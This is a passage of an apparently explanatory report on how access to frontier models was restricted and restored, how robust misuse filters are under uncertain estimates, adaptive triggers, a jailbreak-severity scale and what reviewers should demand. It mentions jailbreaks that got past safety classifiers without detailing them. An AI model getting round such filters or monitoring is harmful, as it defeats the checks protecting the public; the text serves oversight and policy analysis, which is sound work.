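Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had cleared it for trusted defenders while Fable 5 was still under restriction. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) reported that the approval covered more than 100 organizations. This suggests that the government trusted a list of known users more than a filter, although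 it may also have wanted defenders to have the model as soon as possible.

Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin from its launch, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about it. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, so an analyst would have lowered the estimated miss rate for the reported technique. The analyst might also have increased the scale for unknown techniques, because outsiders had found a bypass, even if a minor one, within three days of the launch.

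Access to Mythos then widened in steps. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its code scanner in August and introduced the three tiers on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In November it offered the newest version to vetted security teams and life scientists (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Verified US public-sector defenders could use that version on a government cloud service from 30 November.

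Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says that some of the organizations in the earlier limited programme reported finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure doesn't measure how many they fixed or how many attacks this prevented, but it suggests that excluding defenders can mean losing a substantial benefit. Widening access increases both this benefit and the number of accounts that could leak, so an analyst should re-estimate both at each step.

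### Measures that the developer can reverse

A developer can change a threshold within a day. A new classifier takes longer. Anthropic needed about two weeks for one after the June directive, and several weeks to rewrite and retrain its biology classifier. A developer can close an account immediately, but only once it knows something is wrong. If it publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it.

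A single robustness figure leaves out these differences because it is calculated as if the developer never changes options. Suppose the company in the invented example can accept a loss of 500,000 units over a year. It could start with the narrow filter and switch to the wide one if it counts more than 20 misuses in a month, twice the expected number. In the table, the deviation stays the same all year, and the delay is the time from the start of the year to the switch.

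| Plan | Loss for the year if the estimates are right | Robustness at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter all year | 144,000 | 0.74 |
| Wide filter all year | 204,000 | 2.47 |
| Narrow filter, switching after 1 month | 144,000 | 2.01 |
| Narrow filter, switching after 3 months | 144,000 | 1.48 |
| Narrow filter, switching after 6 months | 144,000 | 1.09 |

With a one-month delay, the adaptive plan has most of the wide filter's robustness without its higher nominal loss. A six-month delay removes most of that gain. A company that had published the weights could not switch at all.

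The plan works only if harm builds up gradually. If the first serious misuse could be a catastrophe, the company should start with the stricter measure and loosen it as evidence arrives. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with almost everything in biology blocked. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

The trigger also has to be reliable. If the estimates are right and the company detects every misuse, it expects to see 10 a month and has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a year. If it detects only one in five, it expects to see 2 a month, and a trigger of more than 4 would have about a 48% chance of a false alarm in a year. Both probabilities assume that misuses happen independently. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure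 to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm accumulate.

Mengesha adds that companies tend to resist fixed triggers because they limit managers' discretion. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans in advance, each stating a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. They could also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act. The scheme is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that companies would file useful plans.

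A trigger based on reported jailbreaks needs a way to rate them. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The company has promised immediate action for the most severe class. The Amazon bypass would probably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might therefore have shortened the dispute in June. But Anthropic proposed these criteria after the dispute, and they support its side, so others should test them on new cases before relying on them.

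### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who can't repeat the tests can still ask the developer for:

- the requirement, the reason for it and proof that someone wrote it down before seeing the results
- the evidence for each scale, including how long red teams spent on each measure
- results from several different starting estimates, including one in which the same jailbreak defeats more than one filter
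- the price of robustness for each option, and which users pay it
- the hazard classes that the formula leaves out, and what each measure would do about another one
- the triggers for revising the choice, who monitors them and how quickly the company can act

In the invented example, the narrow filter's robustness at a critical loss of 18,000 is 0.15 and the wide filter's is 0.10, so an analyst who prefers the narrow filter could truthfully report that it is 50% more robust. The reviewer can check this claim by changing one input at a time. The wide filter becomes more robust if the critical loss is 4% higher, if the narrow filter's estimated miss rate is above 1.2% instead of 1%, or if the narrow filter's scale is above 6 percentage points instead of 4. A reader couldn't see this from a report that gives only one critical loss, one estimate and one unexplained set of scales. The 50% figure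 also doesn't show that both filters tolerate very little error at that critical loss.

Another bad sign is that the developer can't name a result that would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have reached it. In one exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether a score of 5 or an estimate of 30 days would have led to stricter safeguards.
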